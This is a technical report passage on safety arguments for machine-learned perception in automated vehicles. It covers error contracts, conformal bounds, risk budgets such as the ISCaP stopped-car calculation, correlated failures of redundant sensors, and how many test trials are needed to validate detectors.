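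It is better to follow the taxiing method and make "no car" one of the possible outputs than to treat a missed car as a measured distance of infinity. With an infinite distance, a single missed frame would break any limit on the size of the error, and no real detector could meet the contract. The condition on the braking rule needs no change, because it requires one reading of 60 metres or less in time and allows any number of misses before that. Delay limits, such as t in the braking formula, work in the same way. The contract does not determine how often a detector produces a dangerous run of misses.

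False detections are harder to cover in a contract. A false detection makes the vehicle brake, which satisfies an invariant about stopped cars, so a contract derived from that invariant permits any number of them. To limit them, the developer needs a second invariant about traffic behind the vehicle. That invariant depends on how other drivers react, which the developer can't determine from the vehicle's code.

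### Why average error is not enough

A contract with a fixed error limit has to hold at every moment, but developers usually measure a network by its average error. Suppose 10,000 distance measurements have an average error of 0.1 metres. Ten of them could be off by 100 metres and the rest exact, and any one of the ten could cause a crash.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which the average perception error is zero but the controller still fails. The system drifts away from its target unless the controller corrects it. Perception is perfect throughout the normal range except at a single position, where it reports zero, so the average error over the range is zero. When the system reaches that position, the wrong reading causes the controller to send it outside the range. Perception also reports zero outside the range, so the controller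 does nothing and the system drifts away without limit.

Dean and Recht show that a developer can obtain a limit for every position by sampling training data densely and evenly across the whole range. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of quantities that affect the image. Their bound on lost performance shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of samples and p the number of quantities. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for two quantities and 1,024 times as much for six. The proof also assumes that the image depends only on those quantities. On a road, it also depends on rain, paint and the shape of the other car, so their guarantee does not apply to the stopped-car detector.

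Other researchers do not solve this problem. Dean and colleagues concede that machine learning research seldom provides error bounds that hold at every point. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, an August 2026 extension of their method, still assumes a known error bound. *ATOM-CBF* drops the fixed bound and adapts the controller when the network receives unfamiliar inputs, which helps only if the system can recognise them.

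### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

A more modest approach uses a bound that holds most of the time. Conformal prediction computes one from test data without assumptions about how the network works. The developer records the error in each of N trials, sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The error in a new trial will be at or below this value with probability at least 1 − α, provided that trial comes from the same conditions as the old ones. With 99 trials and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

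The bound must hold throughout a run. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide α among the steps, so a 95% guarantee over 90 steps requires about 99.94% at each step. The resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything useful. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by calculating separate bounds for different regions, because a network may be accurate on a straight but inaccurate near a corner. It then computes every state the system could reach if its perception errors stay within those bounds.

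On a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, the new method's best result reduced the total width of the reachable sets by 21% compared with the best bounds that varied only with time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. On a model of a small racing car with LiDAR, the new method could be used to prove that the car stays 21 centimetres from the walls, a small improvement on the older method's 20. So the gain depends on how unevenly the errors are spread.

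Other researchers use such bounds in the controller itself. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) combines them with barrier functions, but assumes bounded sensor noise and an estimator whose behaviour engineers can describe with equations. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) return to the taxiing problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. Their network returns a set of possible positions, and the robot may take only actions that are safe for all of them. When they raised the required probability that the set contains the true position from 95% to 99.5%, the robot failed less often but got stuck more often, because the sets grew and sometimes no action was safe for every position.

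Scarbro and colleagues also note that the guarantee holds only for images like those in the calibration data, while restricting the robot's actions changes where it goes and therefore which images it sees. They suggest collecting new data with the restriction in place and recalibrating, but leave proving that this works to future research.

A 95% chance per run that the contract holds is far too low for a vehicle on public roads. Conformal prediction can support stronger claims, but the formula gives a finite bound only if N is at least 1/α − 1. A developer who wants the contract to hold in all but one run in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration runs, all from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

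## Dividing a risk target into a perception error budget

The perception contract states which errors the controller can tolerate, but even a good detector will sometimes break it. In the argument for the stopped car, the developer has to show that breaches are rare enough to keep crashes per hour within the agreed limit, L. An error budget divides L among particular misperceptions in particular conditions, so testers can measure the detector against each share.

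### Three kinds of target

People often say "target" for three different things:

| Term | Meaning | Example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | The level of risk that counts as reasonable | At most one severe crash per million hours | The developer, within the law |
| Validation target | The test result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion | Three million hours without a severe crash, for 95% confidence | The team that plans the tests |
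| Performance target | A limit on the errors of one component | The detector misses a car ahead in at most 1% of frames | The team that writes the linking argument |

The first two terms come from ISO 21448. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how a developer following the standard derives them. The developer first chooses a reason for accepting some risk, for example that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as a comparable system already in use. The developer then looks for a benchmark, usually in accident statistics, and turns it into a number. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the total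 distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions. The developer may add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) derive a benchmark for motorway driving from German figures for 2019. Drivers covered 252.8 billion kilometres on motorways and caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident per 130,000 hours. They suggest that an automated vehicle should do 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, so its criterion would be one severe crash in roughly one to ten million hours.

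A hazardous behaviour doesn't always cause harm, so the developer can permit it more often than the harm. Annex C of ISO 21448 calculates the permitted rate of the behaviour by dividing the criterion by three probabilities: that the behaviour happens where it could hurt someone, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the result is severe. Suppose a car is close behind in 10% of unnecessary braking events, its driver cannot react in time in half of those, and one collision in five is severe. Only one event in 100 then causes severe harm, so the system may brake unnecessarily 100 times as often as the criterion allows severe harm. Betschinske and colleagues warn that these probabilities can depend on the system itself, so figures from human driving may not apply.

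### How ISCaP divides the risk

The performance target needs a longer derivation, because a single missed frame is a long way from a crash. ISCaP, the linking template by Salay and colleagues, starts from a limit on the probability that, in any given frame, the vehicle has a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that every other component works as designed. The template then divides the limit in four steps:

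1. **By pattern.** A hazardous misperception pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would make the vehicle behave hazardously in it. In one pattern, the vehicle is waiting to turn left and perception misses an oncoming car for several frames. Engineers define the patterns so that they don't overlap, which means that their limits simply add up. A residual term covers crashes that fit none of the patterns.
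2. **By factor.** For each pattern, the probability of a crash is the product of three factors. Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often a dangerous sequence occurs in that scenario. The crash rate is how often a crash follows such a sequence.
3. **By perception condition.** The misperception rate is an average over conditions such as rain, darkness or crowded scenes, which make errors more likely without changing what the vehicle has to do. Engineers take these conditions from their search for triggering conditions.
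4. **By frame.** For each condition, a formula converts the probability of a single-frame error into the probability of a dangerous sequence.

In symbols, the limits have to satisfy

P(crash) ≤ r + Σᵢ cᵢmᵢeᵢ, with mᵢ ≤ Σⱼ sᵢⱼFᵢⱼ(pᵢⱼ).

Here r is the residual; cᵢ, mᵢ and eᵢ are the crash rate, misperception rate and exposure for pattern i; sᵢⱼ is the share of encounters in condition j; pᵢⱼ is the single-frame error rate in that condition; and Fᵢⱼ is the formula from step 4.

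Only pᵢⱼ requires a test of the detector. Exposure comes from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, and the shares can come from weather records or sales figures for cars of different colours. Engineers can estimate the crash rate by injecting misperceptions into a simulator, or set it to 1 to be safe. They also have to show that each pattern includes every dangerous sequence, which they can do by analysing the controller. If they retrain the detector, they only need to update the single-frame error rates and repeat the arithmetic.

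The residual, r, is harder to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing r on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as people. The Tempe vehicle lost its record of a pedestrian's movement whenever it changed her classification, which is not a mistake a human driver would make.

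Developers can use the inequality to derive performance targets for the detector from the acceptance criterion. They can also use it with test results to calculate an upper bound on the crash probability, which they can compare with the criterion.

### The stopped-car calculation

Salay and colleagues work from the bottom up for one pattern, "Stopped Car Ahead". They tested PointPillars, a network that detects objects in LiDAR data, on KITTI, a set of recordings made around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, about half the speed in the earlier examples, and receives ten frames per second. Its tracker drops a car after nine missed frames in a row.

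An encounter begins when the vehicle is just far enough away to brake comfortably and stop 4 metres short of the car. From 40 km/h this takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the tracker drops the car during that time, the vehicle stops braking and may even accelerate. In analysis and simulation, the shortest interruption that caused a crash lasted 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to five frames. Since the tracker keeps following the car until the detector's ninth miss, a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

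If every frame has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

F(p) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The researchers apply this formula separately to normal and crowded scenes. A scene counts as crowded if it has more than ten objects within 40 metres. They use only frames with a car ahead and count only misses of that car. To allow for the limited number of frames, they add a margin from a 99% confidence interval to each measured rate.

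| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution per encounter | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 encounters. The researchers set the crash rate to 1. For exposure, they assume one encounter at every intersection and one intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends an encounter, an exposure of 0.0022. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The researchers do not estimate the residual because they analysed only one pattern.

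Crowded scenes make up less than 5% of the total but contribute 89% of the bound. Under the formula, raising the miss rate from 0.067 to 0.110 makes a dangerous sequence about 180 times as likely. A developer who tested only the average miss rate would overlook this.

The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes. The bound there is higher only because the researchers had just 67 crowded frames, which gave them a wide margin. If they had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same rate, the upper bound on that rate would have been about 0.059 and the total per encounter about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly nine times lower. (This calculation and the others in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.) Based on this budget, the developer should record more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector.

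The bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame is easier to judge as a rate per hour or per kilometre. At ten frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash per 5,000 kilometres at 40 km/h. No regulator would accept this as an actual crash rate, but it is an upper bound for a research detector, and nearly every step in deriving it makes a cautious assumption, except the one that treats misses as independent.

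The calculation also depends on the readable part of the pipeline. If engineers changed the tracker to drop a car after five misses instead of nine, ten missed frames would be enough for a crash, and the bound per encounter would rise to about 0.0064, about 64 times its current value.

Reading the tracker also exposes a weakness in the count of 14, which assumes that the car is already on the tracker's list. If the detector has not yet found the car when the encounter begins, the tracker has no record of it to keep. At 40 km/h, 12 missed frames then leave the vehicle too close to the car to stop in time, even with its hardest braking.

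### Misses that come in runs

The formula for F(p) treats each frame as an independent trial. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, since the car's shape and paint are the same in every frame.

If the misses within an encounter are fully correlated, which is the extreme case, the detector either finds the car in all 55 frames or misses it in all of them. The probability of a dangerous sequence then equals the miss rate, 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110, or about 0.07. By this calculation, which is again this report's own, the misperception rate is about 700 times the published 0.0001, and the vehicle could crash every 7 kilometres. No usable detector is that bad, so the true rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.07. Full correlation also changes the ranking of conditions,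 raising the share of the total from normal scenes to 93%, from 11% with independent misses.

The same uncertainty affects performance targets. Suppose the developer allows one crash into a stopped car per million hours. With 80 encounters per hour, at most one encounter in 80 million may end in a crash. If misses are independent, a detector can meet this limit while missing the car in 3.8% of frames, not far below the 5.2% that PointPillars achieved. If misses are fully correlated, it may miss only one car in 80 million. A single-frame miss rate is therefore almost meaningless as a performance target unless it comes with a limit on how long misses last.

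There is some evidence of how long misses last in practice. Oboril and colleagues ran the same kind of detector on 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft, at five frames per second. They assumed the worst case, in which the car ahead was standing still and the vehicle was driving at the speed limit. Under this assumption, three misses could have led to a severe crash. These lasted 17 frames in total, an average of more than a second each. If the 17 missed frames had been scattered independently over the 25,200 frames recorded, the chance of even two in a row would be only about 1%. Three events are too few to estimate a typical duration, but they are hard to reconcile with independence.

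Salay and colleagues propose using separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. For unusual cars, the important quantity is how common they are on the road. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector always misses, such as a car on a trailer, these cars add 0.001 to the misperception rate, ten times the published total. Lowering the miss rate for ordinary cars would not reduce that amount. The developer has to find out which kinds of car the detector persistently misses, and either train the detector on them or give the vehicle another way to detect them.

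### Redundant sensors

Developers usually add another means of detection by adding a second sensor. If two channels fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p². *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel white paper, applies this to a vehicle with one camera-only channel and one that uses radar and LiDAR. If each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both should fail together once in 100 million hours. Developers could then test each channel to the 10,000-hour standard, which a small fleet can do in months.

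Weast distinguishes this design from the more common one in which software merges all the sensors into a single picture. Merged sensors overlap, but the software may depend on every one of them, so mud on one camera can impair the whole system. The multiplication applies only if each channel can drive the vehicle safely on its own.

It also applies only if the channels fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how sensitive the result is to this condition. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of two equally good channels, the probability that both fail is approximately ρp + p². For p = 10⁻⁴, this gives:

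| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, removes 99% of the benefit.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Giving the networks different architectures made almost no difference. Training them to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Showing them the same object from different sides helped more, though not enough to make their errors independent. These were toy problems,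 and the researchers say the results do not apply directly to a camera paired with a radar.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors in a driving simulator, counting both missed and invented objects as errors. A single detector was wrong on 19% of objects. When five different detectors processed the same camera image, all five were wrong on 4.4%. If their errors had been independent, with each detector wrong on 19%, that figure would have been only 0.03%. No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes, so 4.4% is the lowest error rate that any way of combining these five could achieve. When one detector processed images from five cameras mounted side by side, it was wrong on 9.7% of objects in all five views. Detectors from the same family shared more errors than detectors of different designs. But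 all the detectors used cameras, and the count includes errors that would not matter for safety.

Different kinds of sensor should be less likely to fail together, because different things disturb them. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly. But some causes affect several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the LiDAR together, and that safety violations then became much more frequent. In the same tests, the system coped well when the camera shifted out of position, because it could rely on the LiDAR, but a shifted LiDAR was among the faults that most often led to violations. A developer therefore could not treat that system's two sensors as equal backups for each other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous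 Vehicles* (2026) adds that software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, can corrupt the data before the system combines it.

### The redundancy argument in the RSS paper

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. To reach this target, they propose combining three separately engineered sensing systems by majority vote, so that a dangerous mistake requires at least two systems to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

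By "almost" independent they mean that two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as fully independent systems would. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, any given pair misses it with probability at most cp².
2. There are three pairs, so the probability that the majority misses a danger is at most 3cp².
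3. The same bound holds for ghosts. The probability of either mistake is therefore at most 6cp².

For p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the goal of 10⁻⁹ only if c is less than about 1.7. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, c is approximately 1 + ρ/p, so the correlation ρ would have to stay below about seven in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, the bound would be about 600 times the goal.

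Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small c, but no measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the LiDAR to report nonexistent ones, because particles in the air reflect its laser. They add that many such false detections would make the vehicle drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

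These are good reasons to combine such sensors, but they do not establish that c is below 1.7. In the strong-light tests, camera and LiDAR deteriorate together. More generally, a shared condition can raise c even if the sensors never influence each other. Suppose that two channels fail only in fog, that 1% of driving hours are foggy, and that in each foggy hour each channel independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Averaged over all hours, each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵, as required. But both fail together with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which is 100 times the product of the averages. So c is 100, and the bound is 60 times the goal.

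The developer can avoid this mistake by multiplying failure rates only within each condition and then adding the results across conditions, as ISCaP does for misperception rates. The budget for the stopped car would then have separate lines for fog and strong light, each with its own joint failure rate. Causes that disable both channels at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply or clock, need their own lines, with no multiplication.

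Showing by direct measurement that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system without any argument from redundancy, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. The case for independence must therefore rest mainly on engineering analysis of what the channels share. Annex C of ISO 21448 accepts redundancy on this basis, and Betschinske and colleagues note that such an analysis needs detailed knowledge of the system's internals. They also doubt that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking would usually be affordable or even desirable. In most vehicles, redundancy can therefore reduce only some lines of the budget.

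### Do the numbers give false precision?

Several of the inputs to a bound such as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ are judgements, not measurements. To estimate how much data a direct test of perception would need, Gottschalk and colleagues had to decide what share of the acceptable risk to allocate to perception. They chose between one tenth and one half, which they describe as an ad hoc choice. Combined with their other assumptions, it led to a requirement of between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames, a range of four orders of magnitude.

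Statistical approximations can also mislead. The 67 crowded frames in the ISCaP case contain only about three misses, too few for the standard approximation used there. An exact calculation, which is not in the paper, raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.110 to about 0.154. This makes the bound per encounter about 16 times higher, although the detector and data are the same. Salay and colleagues accept that their template needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

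Different methods also give different answers. Oboril and colleagues use a simpler budget than ISCaP, in which the crash rate equals the rate of severe perception errors multiplied by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a crash. They estimate that probability at about 20% from drone recordings of German motorways. For PointPillars, they get one severe crash every 0.4 hours, whereas the ISCaP bound corresponds to one crash in about 125 hours. The roads and speeds differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap comes from how the methods treat time. Oboril and colleagues count every missed frame as a new error and don't account for a tracker. Counting their three misses as three errors instead of 17 would have given one severe crash every 2.3 hours. They plan to include the duration of errors in a later version.

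There is also no agreed practice for making such choices. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing the road testing needed to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including dividing the criteria and using redundancy. They found none that was both broadly accepted and fully formalised, and none that could completely replace road testing. The required confidence level is also unsettled. ISO 21448 uses 67% in its example but doesn't prescribe a level. Requiring 99% would make the test about four times as long.

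These problems are a strong reason not to present the final figure as the vehicle's crash rate, but a much weaker reason not to make a budget. A developer without a budget still has to decide whether a detector that misses 5% of frames is good enough, and makes the same assumptions without writing them down. In the ISCaP case, a reader can find the 67 frames, the count of 14 and the assumption of independence, and recalculate the result with other values.

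The developer should therefore give a range instead of a single number. The range should include at least one calculation in which misses last as long as they do in recordings and one in which redundant sensors share causes of failure. If the result stays below L throughout the range, the budget supports the claim in the safety case. If it is below L only when misses are independent, the developer needs evidence that they are, and an assessor should treat the claim of independence as undeveloped until the developer has tested it.

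## Testing whether the black box keeps to its budget

Goal G7 is the claim that the detector stays within its error budget, and only tests can support it. The strength of that support depends on the number of independent trials and how closely they resemble the conditions the vehicle will meet.

### How many trials a limit takes

Suppose one line of the budget allows the detector to fail in at most a share α of trials. The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If the true failure rate were α, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − α)ⁿ. Testers want this chance to be at most δ, the risk they accept of passing a detector that exceeds the limit. Solving for n gives the zero-failure bound:

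n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an error probability of 5%, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 trials. At that error probability, n is roughly 3/α, where α is the limit. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials, while cutting the error probability from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more.

The bound of 30,000 trials is a minimum, and a single failure raises it to about 47,000. A detector that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, so this test would reject most detectors that are only slightly better than required. A detector that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. Developers should plan for more trials than the minimum, or for a detector that fails much less often than the limit allows.

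The budget for the stopped car allowed at most one dangerous sequence of misses in 80 million encounters. Testing that directly would take 240 million encounters, or three million hours of driving. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the same target becomes a miss rate of 3.8% per frame, and that assumption alone could reduce the test to as few as 78 frames without a miss.

### What counts as one trial

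Frames from one recording are not independent. As the vehicle approaches a stopped car, the LiDAR records the same car in the same weather dozens of times, so misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses a standard formula for series in which each value depends on the one before: N values with a correlation of ρ between neighbours count as about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.9, for illustration, the 40 labelled frames in a 20-second recording would count as about two. Even two may be too many, because the formula assumes that the correlation fades with time. If the detector never recognises a car on a trailer, the last frame depends on the first as much as the second does, and the whole recording counts as one trial.

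Careful researchers treat each recording, rather than each frame, as an independent sample. The public dataset nuScenes has 6,019 labelled validation frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples whole scenes when calculating confidence intervals on this data, because frames within a scene are strongly correlated.

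Related frames cause a second problem if testers divide them at random between the training and test sets. The detector may then be tested on a frame that was recorded half a second after one it was trained on and is nearly identical to it. ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence. Testers avoid it by keeping all the frames from a recording in the same set.

In the stopped-car case, the natural trial is one encounter with one car, which either breaks the perception contract or doesn't. But 50 encounters on one wet evening share the same rain and road, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent trials. The team needs to test with different cars, on different days and in different places.

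### Moving a threshold to a new condition

Even a large test covers only the conditions in which the team recorded its data. ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and leaves open whether the argument holds in another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) designed a test for this question and tried it on LiDAR-based car detectors.

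A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by discarding its most uncertain boxes. To measure uncertainty, Patel and Jung trained four copies of PointPillars, the network in the ISCaP calculation, from different random starting points. They kept a detection only if at least three of the four networks produced a box for it, then calculated two indicators of its uncertainty. The spatial indicator is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes. The existence indicator is one minus the networks' average confidence, counting a network without a box as zero. A detection passes to the rest of the vehicle if its indicator is at or below a threshold.

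The limit applies to the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged across frames. If a frame has ten accepted detections and one is wrong, its share is 10%. If it has no accepted detections, its share is zero.

The test has three steps:

1. **Select.** In one condition, such as clear weather, a program tries thresholds from the strictest upwards. It keeps the last one for which the data show, at an error probability of 5%, that the share of wrong detections is within the limit, and it stops at the first that fails. The method is called Learn then Test.
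2. **Transfer.** The researchers apply the same threshold, unchanged, to separate test data from another condition, such as rain, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections.
3. **Decide.** If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is "applicable" in the new condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is "not applicable". Otherwise the data do not determine the answer.

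Patel and Jung compared near with far cars and clear weather with rain, in both directions. As a control, they transferred thresholds between two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. They fixed three target limits (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%) and two looser exploratory ones (5% and 10%) before computing any outcome. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

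### The same data counted two ways

When each recorded sequence was treated as a trial, only 5 of the 240 outcomes gave a decision. All five were "applicable" and came from nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%. No outcome at a target limit gave a decision.

By the zero-failure bound, selecting a threshold at the 1% limit takes at least 299 independent trials. Testing it takes at least another 368, because the interval allows only 2.5% error on each side. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes, and the KITTI one has 45 drives. Each part of the data has only 9 to 12 rainy scenes. With ten rainy scenes and no wrong detections, the same test could support a limit of only about 31%.

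When each frame counted as a trial, 168 of the 240 outcomes gave a decision. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI came out "not applicable" in all five divisions. Two transfers between near and far failed in some divisions, and none between clear weather and rain failed in any. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved from near to far or from clear weather to rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two indicators. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions passed every time.

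The frame results overstate the evidence, since the 5% error probability holds only for independent trials, but they are still useful as a warning. Patel and Jung repeated the frame count with whole recordings kept together, and every transfer that had failed in at least four divisions did so again. The sequence result therefore means that two of the most widely used public datasets are too small to answer the question about rain, and an assessor should not take it as reassurance.

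### A score that hides the problem

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In two of the four kinds of transfer below, the score rose while the threshold stopped working:

| Transfer | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
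|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

With the threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit in clear weather, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain. The indicator separated wrong from correct detections about as well as before, but there were more wrong ones, so more got past the threshold and reached the vehicle. The wrong detections also tended to fall in frames with few other accepted boxes, which raised the average per frame.

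Spatial values were generally lower on KITTI than on nuScenes, so a threshold set on nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI instead of 8%. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it cannot reveal such a shift.

Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the change. The rainy scenes also had different locations and traffic, and the label "rain" covers both falling rain and wet roads. They tested only one type of detector and gave their nuScenes networks about half the usual training. The exact figures won't apply to a production vehicle, but AUROC would miss the same problem there because of how the score is defined.

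### The second limit, on missed objects

At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed the frame-based test kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen and used in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the loss. The detectors could meet the limit only by discarding most of the real cars they had found.

Some thresholds kept almost no detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having a zero share of wrong ones, so a detector that reports no cars meets any limit on wrong detections. On nuScenes, the four-network vote had already reduced the detections to 39.8% of the labelled cars, so keeping 29% of those would leave about one labelled car in nine detected.

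Patel and Jung conclude that the safety case needs a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the motion planner. This target should be derived from the same acceptance criterion as the first and tested in the same conditions. For the stopped car, it matters more than the first target, since a false box cannot make the vehicle drive into the car. The detector could still meet the minimum share while always missing the same kind of car, but the perception contract's limit on consecutive misses covers that case.

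Simulation can help set the balance between the two limits. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) left out the detector and altered the list of objects sent to the controller. The simulated vehicle had to cross a one-way street through a stream of five cars with right of way. The researchers chose a controller that looked for a gap in the traffic using readable rules, because such rules make causes easier to trace. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

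| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The details depend on the scene. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by about seven, while rotating them to the left made no significant difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Errors that lasted for a whole run were worse than intermittent errors, as the earlier analysis of consecutive misses would suggest.

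The comparison to the baseline has a problem. In the runs with lasting errors, a single random draw at the start determined whether the simulator injected the error, with a probability of 1% to 50%. On average, about 18% of these runs contained an error, yet the average closest distance to another car fell by 1.73 metres across all of them. For the errors alone to explain that drop, the affected runs would have had to lose about 9.5 metres each, but the baseline average was only 8.62. The two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, so the multiples in the table are uncertain.

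The ranking of errors is more reliable, because the researchers tested missed and phantom cars under the same settings. The odds of a collision were 2.3 times as high with missed cars as with phantom cars. This supports a strict limit on misses, at least at intersections like this one. The result doesn't measure how often a real detector makes either mistake, because the researchers chose the error rates.

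### Conditions with hardly any data

A single result for the whole test set can conceal a condition in which the detector barely works. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divided the results of a camera detector by weather and time of day, using the BDD100K driving dataset:

| Condition | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
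| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

Their method estimates the rate and its uncertainty separately for each condition, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The weighted average for people was the same as the simple one, 65%, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large. For the other kinds of object they list, the factor was between 15 and 25. The simple average treats every person as a trial from the same conditions, so its uncertainty is small because thousands of people were in good light, even though only 22 were in fog.

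Herd and colleagues would use the foggy result as a reason to collect more data or restrict driving in fog, but it supports the stronger conclusion that the detector's weakness in fog is real, unless most of the 22 people come from a handful of images. Twenty-two people are too few to give a precise rate, but if the detector found 65% of people in fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be below one in 10,000.

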